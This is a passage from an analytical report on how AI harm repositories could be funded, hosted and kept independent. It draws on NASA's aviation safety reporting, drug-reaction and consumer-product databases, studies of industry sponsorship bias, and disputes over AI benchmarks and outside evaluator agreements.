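That result matters for AI harm records because the people best placed to notice a missing case may work for a small charity or a local newspaper. But a satellite takes the same photographs regardless of who can see them, and Celera had already sequenced its genes, so neither study measured how many contributors openness might deter, which was the problem GISAID set out to solve. The studies are therefore stronger evidence for opening records based on published news than for opening confidential reports.

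### Choosing access terms for a harm record

A full download lets critics check for favouritism without asking the steward. It also lets others host copies, which could reduce the AI Incident Database's bandwidth bills. The main drawback is the privacy risk, because the steward can't recall downloaded copies.

GISAID's restrictions also make research harder to check. *Phylogeographic evaluation of the effectiveness of Canadian travel restrictions* lists the reference numbers of the sequences it used, but its authors can share the sequences only with registered users. If an AI incident repository had similar terms, unregistered readers could not repeat the counts in studies that used it.

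A short delay before release can give editors time to remove private details or let a contributor finish an analysis. The Celera study suggests keeping the delay short, since some of the research it prevents is never done later. Each delayed record could carry a reason and a date on which it opens automatically, as Pathoplexus's restrictions do. Otherwise a delay can become permanent, as the fate of the six-month limit in the 2006 proposal shows. Sponsors would have to wait as long as everyone else.

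A repository can publish what happened while limiting access to medical files or private chats. *Large-scale genomic surveillance reveals immunosuppression drives mutation dynamics in persistent SARS-CoV-2 infections* describes a similar system in Denmark. Researchers put the virus sequences in the GISAID database, but only people at authorised institutions can apply for the linked patient records, and the application process typically takes up to six months.

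Restricting access protects patients but would shut out most journalists. A restricted tier could also be used to hide embarrassing facts. A steward could limit that risk by listing in advance which details belong there, such as addresses and health records, and keeping the names of companies and products public.

Removing names may not be enough to protect people. GISAID removed the developers' names from the emails it published, but left "Outbreak.info" in one letter and CoV-Spectrum's web address in another, so anyone could work out whom the letters concerned. A harm repository would need to check whether the remaining details identify a person, especially if the case is unusual or happened in a small town.

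**Published rules for refusing access, with a right of appeal,** protect critics from losing access for their criticism. A steward could give written reasons and advance notice, except where a leak is still under way. It could set a deadline for deciding appeals and choose reviewers who have no role in running the repository. It could also publish how many people it refused each year and why. This takes staff time, and a company could use appeals to wear the steward down. A small repository might therefore do better to keep so little behind a login that it rarely has to refuse anyone.

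The right to copy and continue a repository protects users even when every other safeguard fails. However, some contributors may share less because of it, and a careless successor could spread errors under a similar name.

An open licence can cover the public records, but not private evidence. An outside archive could keep a sealed copy of that evidence and release it only to a successor that accepts the same privacy rules. Contributors would need to agree to this when they submit, because asking thousands of them after the steward has failed would take months, and some would be unreachable by then.

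## Safety reports held by a separate host

A repository receives private evidence only if someone is willing to send it, and a person who has made a dangerous mistake has good reason not to report it to an organisation that can punish them. One answer, which American aviation has relied on since 1976, is for a separate host to hold safety reports, with no power to punish the people who send them or the people they describe.

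### Why pilots distrusted the regulator's own scheme

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Dulles Airport in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Its crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

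The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which writes and enforces the rules for American aviation, started a reporting scheme in spring 1975. It promised not to discipline people for most of the mistakes they reported. Most aviation organisations opposed the scheme anyway, and few reports came in.

Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, traces the distrust to an earlier FAA study of near collisions. Pilots and others who had supplied information believed the FAA had manipulated or left out some of it. The FAA also withdrew the study's promise of immunity after about a year, then abandoned the study because so few people kept reporting.

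The FAA therefore asked NASA, the US space and aeronautics agency, to take over. NASA does research and can't discipline pilots. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976, and the number of reports rose roughly tenfold.

Since the FAA had already offered leniency in 1975, the rise in reporting after NASA's arrival suggests that people also cared who would read their reports. But the FAA had also agreed to keep the names of airlines and aircraft models out of the database, and in return the main aviation organisations recommended the system to their members. It is unknown how much each change contributed to the increase.

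### What happens to a report

The steps below combine the FAA's current rules, from *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), with an account by Reynard, a former director of the system, in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*.

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else describes an event on a form. A strip on the form holds the sender's name and contact details.
2. NASA checks whether the report concerns a crime or an accident. If so, it passes the report to investigators and the FAA with the name still attached.
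3. An expert in that kind of aviation work reads every other report and may phone the sender with questions.
4. NASA stamps the strip with the date, returns it to the sender as a receipt and keeps no copy.
5. The analyst deletes anything else that could identify a person, company or aircraft.
6. NASA sends urgent hazards to organisations that can fix them. It publishes selected reports in a searchable database and a monthly newsletter.

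After the fourth step, NASA no longer has the sender's name to disclose, which protects people better than a promise of confidentiality alone. The FAA says that NASA has never breached confidentiality.

Reynard distinguishes two kinds of protection. The first stops the FAA from using a report to NASA as evidence against anybody, unless the report concerns a crime or an accident. The second limits the penalty when the FAA learns of the same event in another way.

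Suppose a pilot drifts away from the assigned altitude and a controller notices. The FAA can still investigate and formally find that the pilot broke a rule. But it won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate if the pilot meets four conditions:

- The pilot sent NASA a report within 10 days and can prove it, usually with the returned strip.
- The mistake wasn't deliberate.
- It didn't involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
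- The FAA hasn't found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.

This is a safe harbour, a legal promise not to use a report made in good faith against the person who made it, or to do so only in limited ways. Reynard thought a reporting system could perhaps start without the limit on penalties, but not without the ban on using reports as evidence.

### The regulator could still change the terms

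NASA controlled the reports, but the FAA paid for the system and decided how lenient to be. In March 1979, FAA head Langhorne Bond announced that he would end the waiver of penalties. At that time, one report protected everyone involved in an event, including people who hadn't filed it. Bond said this had blocked 116 cases against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, while the FAA had completed 324. One airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have broken a rule.

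Congressman John Burton, who led the committee overseeing the FAA, disputed those figures. He found that about 28% of the blocked cases had failed because the FAA didn't ask NASA in time whether anyone had filed a report. In another 40%, FAA inspectors had pointed to faults in the FAA's equipment or procedures.

The FAA also had a stake in the reports' contents because it runs air traffic control. Shortly before Bond's announcement, a study based on ASRS reports had contradicted the FAA's projections of near collisions in controlled airspace. Eisenbraun quotes critics who suspected that the FAA wanted to weaken a source of embarrassing findings. Bond's motive remains uncertain, since he had also begun a wider campaign against rule-breaking.

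After a congressional hearing and protests from pilots and controllers, the two sides compromised. Since July 1979 only a person who files a report gets the waiver, and the FAA completes its investigation either way. The FAA also wrote the ban on using reports as evidence into its regulations, which made the ban harder to withdraw quietly. Reynard believed that if the broader waiver had been kept, pilots would eventually have lost both the waiver and the whole system.

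A separate host therefore kept the names safe but couldn't protect the bargain that encouraged people to report. Protecting that bargain took organised pilots and controllers, and a congressional committee willing to question the regulator. The system also depends on a single sponsor. An undated Aviation Week item describes two trade groups worrying that the FAA might close the system to save the remaining $400,000.

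### Reports, costs and current status

The designers expected about 2,000 reports a year but soon received more than 5,000. By April 2026 the total had passed 2.3 million. ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) puts the average for early 2025 at 11,000 reports a month. In February 2026 NASA received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts, about one alert for every 250 reports.

Airline and air taxi pilots sent 53% of the February reports. Air traffic controllers sent 3%, down from 44.5% in the 1970s. Controllers now have a separate reporting programme, and those it covers can't use NASA reports to avoid FAA penalties. The fall therefore probably reflects where controllers get protection and is a poor measure of how often they make mistakes. Similarly, if an AI company's staff sent few reports, the reason might be a weaker safe harbour rather than a safer product.

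In 2024 NASA contracted a private firm, Booz Allen Hamilton, to run the system until as late as April 2029. The contract is worth up to $38.4 million and also covers a similar system for railways. That is at most $7.7 million a year, or about $64 for each of 120,000 aviation reports, excluding the cost of NASA's own staff. NASA's 2016 contract was worth up to $33.9 million over five years, so the cost has stayed fairly steady.

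The system is still running and reached its 50th anniversary in April 2026. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* reports that the US government asked for comments in June 2025 on how well the system works.

### Whether it made flying safer

Some reports clearly led to fixes. One report described a controller near Las Vegas who cleared a pilot to descend to 3,500 feet on a moonless night, although the minimum safe altitude there was 4,800 feet. It was the second such report. NASA told the FAA, which changed its procedures.

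Examples like this can't show how many accidents the system prevented, a number NASA itself calls "unknowable". The FAA might have found some of the hazards anyway. In 1979 the FAA's regional directors unanimously told Bond that the system had given them no significant new information, though their judgement also supported their employer's case. The system's advisory committee, drawn from the aviation community, valued the system highly but admitted that it had not yet led to significant organisational change.

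Flying has become much safer since 1976, but aircraft and navigation equipment have improved too. All of American aviation got the reporting system at once, so researchers have no similar group without it. They could compare other countries, which copied the system at different times, but serious accidents are so rare that even a large effect might be hard to detect.

The reports also don't give reliable accident or error rates, because nobody knows how many events go unreported. They are more useful for explaining why mistakes happen. More than 70% of them describe human error, often the sender's own. This is good evidence that people will admit mistakes to a host they trust, but much weaker evidence that admitting them saves lives. Also, many of the favourable accounts of the system come from people who ran it.

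### How Uppsala pays for a record of drug reactions

The Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden keeps VigiBase, the World Health Organization's (WHO) database of suspected drug reactions, which combines reports from national drug safety centres around the world. The centre doesn't depend on a regulator's budget. WHO and the Swedish government founded it in 1978 as an independent nonprofit. Each appoints three members of its board, according to the centre's *Scientifically and financially independent*.

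Most of its money comes from selling WHODrug Global (a dictionary of medicines) and related products. One medicine can have dozens of brand names in different countries. The dictionary links these names to the active ingredients, so a drug company running a trial in 20 countries can consistently record what its patients are taking.

Selling a dictionary is safer for the record than selling access or influence. If the centre warns that a company's best-selling drug may damage the liver, the dictionary will still be just as useful to that company, and cancelling the subscription would disrupt its own trials. Unlike sponsorship of the AI Incident Database (AIID), the subscription doesn't buy early access. It also gives the company no say in the warning's wording.

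The arrangement still leaves the centre exposed to the drug industry, whose products are the subject of its safety reports. It might hesitate to support stricter reporting rules for every manufacturer, for example, because doing so could offend many customers at once. It might also assign its best staff to the dictionary, or lose most of its income to a cheaper competitor. WHO's *Uppsala Reports* describes the funding model as ensuring scientific independence, but WHO helped to found the centre and appoints part of its board. A stronger test would compare how quickly the centre investigates similar warning signs about drugs made by its customers and drugs made by other companies.

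Outsiders would struggle to carry out that test. Drug safety staff in the participating countries can search the individual reports. The public can see only totals for each drug, which the VigiAccess website breaks down by type of reaction, age group, sex, year and region. Withholding the reports protects patients, whose age, illness and country might together identify them, but it also prevents journalists from checking how the centre assessed any one case.

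An AI harm repository could sell a similar product, such as a reference list showing which AI model each commercial product uses and when the supplier changed it. Insurers and hospitals might pay for the list while the incident records stayed free. But drug companies need a common dictionary partly because they submit trial results to regulators, and few AI companies face a comparable demand for consistent names. A repository that spent heavily on the list before anyone required it could end up with a second service to fund.

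### SaferProducts.gov names the manufacturer

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) takes almost the opposite approach to NASA. Its website SaferProducts.gov, which opened in 2011, publishes individual reports about strollers, heaters and other household goods, naming the manufacturer but not the person who complained. The commission isn't a separate host, because it can also seek recalls and fines.

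Section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act had long restricted what the commission could reveal. The commission must normally notify a company at least 15 days before releasing information that would identify the company as a product's maker, and must take reasonable steps to ensure that the information is accurate and fair. Companies are legally required to report dangerous defects, but the commission must usually keep those reports secret unless the company agrees to release them or formal action has begun.

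A 2008 law exempted the public database from section 6(b) and gave it a faster procedure. The exemption covers reports from consumers, health professionals and public bodies, but not the defect reports that companies must file. Shoppers can therefore read a parent's report about a cot, but often can't read any defect report the manufacturer filed about it.

The federal appeals court ruling *Company Doe v. Public Citizen* (4th Cir. 2014) describes the procedure. Before publishing a report, the commission sends it to the manufacturer, which can object that some of it is confidential or "materially inaccurate", meaning false or misleading in a way that would affect a reasonable consumer's decision. If the commission agrees that the report is materially inaccurate, it must correct the report or leave it out. Otherwise it must publish the report within 20 business days of receiving it.

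The deadline is the most useful part for an AI harm repository, because it stops a company from delaying a record indefinitely. The notice also lets the manufacturer correct mistakes, such as a report that blames the wrong supplier. But the manufacturer knows the rules and has lawyers, while the person who sent the report may have no way to answer technical objections. A repository could reduce this imbalance by showing each objection to the sender and publishing how many entries it changed or dropped as a result.

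### Company Doe

The first legal challenge to the database shows how a company's objection can lead to secrecy. A local government agency had submitted a report linking a baby's death to the company's product. The company objected, and the commission offered several corrected versions. The company rejected them all and sued in 2011 to stop publication.

The company also asked to sue anonymously and in secret, because public court papers would reveal what it wanted to keep out of the database. The judge took nine months to rule on that request, and under the court's rules everything stayed sealed until he did. In July 2012 he ruled for the company on both points. He found that the report was materially inaccurate and didn't describe a harm related to the product's use, and he permanently barred the commission from publishing it.

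The public got the decision three months later, with nearly all the facts blacked out. Public Citizen's *Federal appeals court orders records in the “Company Doe” case unsealed* quotes a passage in which the judge discusses the report's contents, with every detail hidden. The commission appealed but dropped the appeal in December. Public Citizen and two other consumer groups carried on, but they could challenge only the secrecy, not the ban on publication.

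In April 2014 the appeals court ordered the lower court to unseal the whole case. It held that a company's fear for its reputation can't override the public's constitutional right to see court records. Mondaq's *Looking to Litigate in Secret* identifies the company as Ergobaby, a maker of baby carriers. But the ban on publishing the report remained, according to *Silverman Comments on Ruling Unsealing Records in Challenge to Public Listing* (2014) by Shook, Hardy & Bacon, a law firm that represented manufacturers in the appeal.

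The company may have been right about the report, since a judge who saw all the evidence agreed with it, but the process was still dangerous. For nine months, outsiders couldn't check whether the commission was protecting the public or the judge was being too generous to the company, and the commission then stopped defending its decision. A small nonprofit would find such a lawsuit even harder to afford. One case doesn't show how often companies get reports changed, but a steward who sees how expensive a single dispute can be might avoid difficult entries.

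### The commission loses its independence

The CPSC was designed to be partly independent of the president, who could not normally dismiss its commissioners over policy. In May 2025 its three Democratic commissioners voted to keep staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, President Trump's cost-cutting team, out of the building. The president fired all three later that day. A judge reinstated them, but an appeals court upheld the firings in September 2026.

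The Supreme Court had already ruled in June that the president could fire members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The judge cited both decisions in closing the commissioners' case on 30 November (Bicycle Retailer and Industry News, *Fired CPSC commissioners' case officially closed by judge*, 2026).

The commission also lacked enough members to take formal votes until September, when a second new commissioner joined, as the CPSC's *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze* (2026) announced. Former staff told Consumer Reports they feared the agency was weaker than ever after more than a year of cuts. The CPSC says its inspector general has credited the current leadership with fixing old management problems. Both could be true, because a better-managed agency can still have too few people.

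The 2008 law still requires the commission to publish reports on SaferProducts.gov, and the firings aren't evidence that anyone altered or blocked one. But the commission's leaders decide how to answer manufacturers' objections and whether to fight a lawsuit like Ergobaby's. They now know they can lose their jobs for displeasing the president, who might favour a particular company or industry.

A government host can also make people worry about their own data. In September 2026 Democratic lawmakers asked the commission to halt a project to modernise its public health data because they feared the administration was seeking too much access to private information (Robles, 2026, *Democrats urge consumer product agency halt public health modernization project*). Someone deciding whether to send their chat history to an AI repository might have the same concern, even if the repository never misused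 the data.

### The three systems compared

| | Aviation Safety Reporting System | Uppsala Monitoring Centre | SaferProducts.gov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The regulator, the FAA | Mostly buyers of a drug dictionary | US taxpayers |
| Who holds the reports | NASA, which can't punish anyone | An independent foundation, which can't punish anyone | The regulator |
| Whose names appear | Nobody's | Drugs, but not patients or people who report | Products and manufacturers, but not people who report |
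| What the public sees | Selected reports without identifying details | Totals for each drug | Individual reports, which companies can comment on |
| Main source of pressure | One funder, which is also a subject of the reports | Customers whose drugs are in the database | Lawsuits from manufacturers, and the president |

Removing company names helped persuade the aviation industry to cooperate, but it would prevent an AI harm repository from showing which companies' products keep failing.

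The aviation system also excludes accidents from its protections. Reynard explains that the events it covers seldom lead to lawsuits, because usually nobody was hurt. Most AIID records allege that someone was hurt, so a confidential host modelled on aviation would instead suit near misses in AI, such as a wrong drug dose that a nurse notices in time. It would work alongside a public repository that names companies and records actual harms, but couldn't replace it.

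### What AI lacks

The FAA's offer not to suspend a pilot's certificate is valuable because pilots can't work without one. AI engineers need no licence, so those who report a dangerous failure are more likely to fear dismissal or a lawsuit from their employer, which a regulator's promise not to punish them wouldn't prevent. Safe harbours in AI laws would therefore have to restrain employers as well as officials. Companies' own fear of being sued needs a different remedy, such as a law protecting reports from discovery in lawsuits. Connell's *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* reports that the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for former soldiers, already had such a law when it copied the aviation system with NASA's help.

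The FAA's power also makes the reports useful. NASA doesn't order anyone to fix a hazard or check whether they have, because people might stop trusting it if it took sides. It can hold back because the FAA can change a procedure or, as the Society of Hospital Medicine points out in a critique of medical incident reporting, ground a whole fleet. No AI regulator has comparable control over every model in use. If an AI company ignored a host's warning about a fault, people might decide that reporting was a waste of time. Reynard thought that most people would stop sending reports if they saw no results.

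Aviation also involves a narrower range of work than AI. Pilots fly similar aircraft under common rules, so a crew in Boston can learn from a near miss in Denver. NASA can cover most of the field with analysts who know cockpits, control towers and maintenance. A general AI host would need people who understood medicine, lending, policing and many other fields.

It would be easier to start with AI used in a profession that already has licences and a regulator. Nurses, for example, could report mistakes by an AI prescribing tool to a host outside their hospital, and a nursing board could promise not to penalise them for errors they reported promptly. Like NASA, the host could return the sender's details and keep no copy. But a nurse can usually describe only what appeared on the screen. To find out why the tool suggested the wrong dose, the host would still need logs from the company that built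 it.

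## What industry funding does to findings, and the safeguards tried

An AI company that gives a repository money or logs may affect what the repository publishes, even if everyone involved is honest. Medicine offers the best measurements of this effect, because researchers have spent decades comparing company-funded trials with other trials. They have many company-funded trials to study, since the drug and device industry funds six times as many clinical trials as the US government, according to Devji and Busse (2017) in *Cochrane in CORR®: Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome*.

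### How sponsorship shifts the results of drug trials

The main review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), comes from Cochrane, an international network that summarises medical evidence. It combined 75 papers that each compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or devices with other studies. Together the papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

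*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* found that sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to conclude that the sponsor's product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). At that ratio, if 60 of 100 independent trials favoured a drug, about 76 of 100 sponsored trials would.

The conclusions of sponsored studies also agreed with their results only 0.83 times as often as in other studies, though this figure comes from just six papers and its interval runs from 0.70 to 0.98. For example, a paper might recommend a new drug as a promising option after a trial found that it works no better than an old one.

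Poor methods don't seem to explain the difference. Reviewers routinely check whether a trial assigned patients to treatments at random and whether patients knew which treatment they were getting. Lundh and colleagues concluded that the flaws these checks look for can't explain the bias, so a sponsored trial can pass them all and still have results biased towards the sponsor.

A possible innocent explanation is that companies pay for large trials only when they already expect a drug to work, while universities test more drugs that are unlikely to work. The review can't rule this out because nobody assigns funders to trials at random.

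Trials that compare two companies' drugs are a better test, because both sponsors are in the same business. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* examined 192 trials that compared a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, with another statin or a different drug. The odds of a result favouring the tested drug were about 20 times as high when its maker paid as when the rival's maker paid, though the confidence interval is very wide, from about 4 to 93. If companies only backed drugs that were better, the winner shouldn't depend so heavily on who paid. A company can still pick a comparison it expects to win, such as its own drug at a high dose against a rival's at a low one.

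Newer evidence shows the same pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 highly cited trials with industry funding. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and in 80% of those with mixed funding. The paper reports an odds ratio of 2.9, which makes the difference sound larger than it is, because 92% is only 1.15 times 80%. The two groups may also have addressed different questions, and highly cited trials are a poor guide to ordinary ones.

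### Reviews of passive smoking

The effect can be much larger when authors summarise other people's evidence, which is closer to what a repository's editors do. Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero (1998) collected 106 review articles on the health effects of passive smoking, published between 1980 and 1995. Authors with tobacco industry ties wrote 31 of them and concluded in 29 (94%) that passive smoking was not harmful. Other authors reached that conclusion in 10 of the remaining 75 (13%).

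Based on the study's percentages, authors with industry ties were about seven times as likely as other authors to reach this conclusion. BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* reported that they were 88 times more likely, but 88 is the study's odds ratio. The sevenfold difference is still far larger than any in the drug review.

Barnes and Bero adjusted for each article's quality, peer-review status, topic and year, and found that industry ties were the only factor clearly linked to its conclusion. But the companies may have sought out scientists who already doubted that passive smoking was dangerous, in which case the funding did not change their views. This kind of selection could also bias a harm repository, because a sponsor that could choose which editor to pay could get more lenient records without asking that editor for anything.

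Bero also co-wrote the Cochrane review and the statin study, so these are less independent of each other than three separate teams would be.

### How a sponsor can change a finding

In Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017), the Cochrane team says a sponsor can influence a study by how it frames the question, designs and runs the study, analyses the data, selects results for publication and words the conclusion. A sponsor can do most of these things without making a false statement.

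Each has a close equivalent in a harm repository:

- **Question:** a sponsor pays for a project on attacks by outsiders, but not for one on products that fail on their own.
- **Design:** an entry rule requires a court finding, so settled cases never count.
- **Wording:** a title blames "user error" for a failure that the product made easy.
- **Non-publication:** a company that supplied the logs refuses permission to release the record.

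Failing to publish results can distort a whole field. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials* (Turner et al., 2008) compared journal articles with the files of the US drug regulator, to which companies had to report every trial they used to seek approval. The regulator judged 38 of 74 trials positive, and all but one of those were published. Of the other 36, 22 were never published, 11 were published with a positive slant, and 3 were published as the regulator saw them. A doctor who read only the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, while the regulator's figure was 51%.

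Turner's team could measure this only because the regulator held a list that the companies couldn't edit. AI has no equivalent list of every failure a company knows about.

### The Council for Tobacco Research

Two American institutions took industry money to study the harm that the industry's products caused, with very different results. The first began in January 1954, when tobacco companies ran a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers promising to fund research into smoking and health through a new committee. The committee became the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964.

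The council looked respectable because outside scientists on an advisory board assessed grant applications, and grantees could publish in ordinary journals. When K. Michael Cummings and colleagues surveyed its grantees for a 1991 paper, the great majority said that smoking was addictive and caused serious, often fatal diseases, so the council evidently didn't require its scientists to deny the danger.

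Much of the tobacco companies' research money went to questions about the basic biology of cancer, and few of the answers could hurt cigarette sales. The companies could also cite the continuing research as a sign that nobody yet knew whether smoking caused cancer.

The council had a second, less public stream of grants. In 1995 Bero, Barnes and colleagues described leaked documents from the tobacco company Brown & Williamson, which showed industry lawyers choosing "special projects" that bypassed the scientific board. Some of these projects produced evidence or expert witnesses for the companies' lawsuits.

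The council closed after the industry's legal settlements of 1998. In 2006, federal judge Gladys Kessler found that the companies had used it as part of a decades-long fraud. The honesty of individual researchers is not enough to judge independence by, because the companies could have gotten what they wanted through the choice of topics even if every grantee reported accurately.

### The Health Effects Institute

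The Health Effects Institute (HEI) in Boston studies the health effects of air pollution, including exhaust fumes. Car makers and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set it up in 1980, when the two distrusted each other's science. They chose Archibald Cox, the Watergate prosecutor whom President Nixon had fired, to chair its board.

The EPA and the makers of vehicles and engines have traditionally each paid about half of the Health Effects Institute's core costs. A finding that exhaust is harmless would embarrass the EPA, and a finding of serious harm could cost the manufacturers billions of dollars, so a result that favoured either side would alarm the other.

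HEI also separates the people who choose a study from the people who judge it. One committee of scientists selects and oversees projects. A second committee reviews each finished report and writes a commentary on its strengths and weaknesses. HEI publishes both, even when the study found nothing. Sponsors can suggest topics, but they can't stop a report. The institute doesn't recommend policies, which gives each side one less reason to attack it.

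Its hardest test was the Six Cities study. Harvard researchers had followed 8,111 adults in six US cities for 14 to 16 years. In 1993 they reported that, after adjusting for smoking and other risks, people in the most polluted city were 26% more likely to die during the study than those in the least polluted. The EPA relied on this and a larger American Cancer Society study when it tightened its limits on fine particles in 1997. Industry groups and some members of Congress demanded the data, but Harvard had promised the participants confidentiality.

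Harvard agreed to let HEI arrange an independent reanalysis. An expert panel chose a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa, and Harvard's original records were shared with the team in confidence. The team checked a sample of the records against the paper questionnaires, repeated the calculations and then tried many other statistical models. In 2000 it reported a figure of 28%, almost identical to Harvard's. But it also found that the risk was concentrated among people with less education, and that in the Cancer Society's data sulphur dioxide seemed to matter as well as particles.

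The car makers had helped pay for a result that supported stricter rules on their products. This is much better evidence of independence than a promise in a contract, though it is only one case. The reanalysis used the same participants, so it couldn't rule out some unmeasured difference between the cities. The dispute continued, and in 2013 a House of Representatives committee subpoenaed the data.

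Split funding also leaves HEI vulnerable if either side withdraws. The public half comes through the EPA, which announced in July 2025 that it would close its own research office, a sign that federal funding for this kind of science now has little protection. If the EPA stopped paying and manufacturers continued, HEI would become an industry-funded institute even if no manufacturer had tried to capture it. If the manufacturers left too, it would have to find a new sponsor quickly.

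A harm repository could copy HEI's two committees more easily than its funding arrangement. When HEI began, a regulator had a legal duty to control vehicle exhaust, and the industry had to follow its rules. No AI regulator has yet put developers under a similar obligation.

### OpenAI and the FrontierMath problems

Apart from incident repositories, the main shared records in AI are benchmarks and leaderboards that compare models. They have already been the subject of disputes over money and access.

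Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks progress in AI, released FrontierMath, a test of original, very hard mathematics problems, in November 2024. Epoch paid mathematicians to write the problems and kept them unpublished so that models couldn't learn the answers. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved just over 25% of them. No earlier model had solved more than 2%. The same day, Epoch added a note to its paper disclosing that OpenAI had supported the project.

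Besides donating, OpenAI had access to most of the problems and their solutions, and many of the mathematicians hadn't known this. After a contributor complained online in January 2025, Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised. He said that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for openness. OpenAI had made only a verbal promise not to train on the problems.

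There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke its promise. In April 2025 Epoch tested the public release of o3, which solved about 10% of the problems, compared with 25% in OpenAI's own test. Much of the gap could be innocent, because OpenAI had given its model more computing time, tested a different version and used an earlier set of problems. But when the 25% figure made headlines, outsiders had no way to tell an innocent gap from a suspicious one.

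Epoch has since disclosed that OpenAI owns the 300 core problems. It withholds the solutions to 50 of them so that anyone can compare a model's score on those 50 with its score on the rest. This is an improvement, but the small sample makes the comparison imprecise. If a model solves a quarter of the problems, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to about 13 percentage points between the two groups.

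OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath would have caused much less trouble if it hadn't included access to the benchmark's answers. This suggests that a repository should disclose what a funder can see as well as what it pays.

### How Chatbot Arena treated different companies

Chatbot Arena, which academics at Berkeley started in 2023, ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a question, gets answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. Companies soon began advertising their positions on its leaderboard.

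In April 2025 Shivalika Singh and colleagues published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a study of about two million of these contests and 243 models from 42 providers. They found that a few companies could test many unreleased versions privately and publish a score for only the best one. Meta tested 27 private versions in the run-up to releasing Llama 4.

A company can raise its score by testing many versions and keeping the best result, even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose random variation in the votes typically shifts a rating by 10 points. A company that submits one version will, on average, get an accurate score. The best of 27 identical versions will score about 20 points too high.

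The study also found that companies received very different amounts of data. It estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the contest data, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared about 30%. In an experiment, adding more of this data to a model's training raised its success rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on a separate test that imitates the arena.

The leaderboard's operators rejected the charge of unfairness. They pointed out that they had published their policy on private testing in 2024, that any provider could submit as many models as it liked, and that a released model's rating reflects new votes, which gradually correct a score that was high by luck. They also objected that the experiment had measured gains on the imitation test rather than on the arena. The point about new votes is sound. But providers didn't use private testing equally, even though the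 policy allowed it, because small laboratories couldn't afford to build 27 versions of a model.

The critics had an interest too. Several worked for Cohere, a company whose own models appear on the leaderboard.

Before the study appeared, Meta had topped most rivals with a version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation, but the ordinary public version later ranked far lower. The leaderboard's operators said that Meta hadn't met their expectations, and they had already tightened their rules on labelling tuned models by the time the study came out. The leaderboard has since become a company that has large investors and sells evaluations to AI developers. In January 2026 it raised money at a valuation of $1.7 billion and shortened its name to Arena.

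The unequal treatment came from private access and from rules that favoured companies with the resources to exploit them. Nobody has shown that a developer paid for a better rank. A harm repository could also treat companies unequally if it let them comment on draft records about themselves. A large developer might send a lawyer's reply to all 50 drafts that name it, while a start-up might answer none. The published records would then favour the large developer, even though both companies had the same right to comment.

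### What evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI may publish

In autumn 2026 two leading developers let outside evaluators work inside their companies under agreements that set out who controls publication. This makes the agreements useful models for a repository that wants private logs.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced access for METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Six METR staff can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk teams do, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors.

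| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto over findings | None | None merely because a finding is unfavourable | Transluce has editorial control, except on internal-only models |
| Redaction | Anthropic may require it within preset categories, and decides what falls in them | OpenAI may request it for confidential information | OpenAI may request it for intellectual property and other non-public information |
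| What the evaluator may say about the cuts | Whether Anthropic made any, and whether findings depended on them | How they affect the conclusions | Whether they meaningfully affected the conclusions |

METR's first major report under close access, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR freely gave its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which is a broader right than the preset categories in the table. That may be because METR's access began in August, before the October announcement.

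Anthropic said the cuts removed details that could help other developers move faster. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish admitted the cuts made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's reason is plausible, but only METR and Anthropic can judge whether each cut was necessary. METR noted that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

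The public still learned something from the report that it wouldn't have otherwise. In August Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa describes a private version in which the central estimate was just below two and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's wording was accurate but made the effect sound smaller, a slant similar to that of favourable conclusions in sponsored drug trials.

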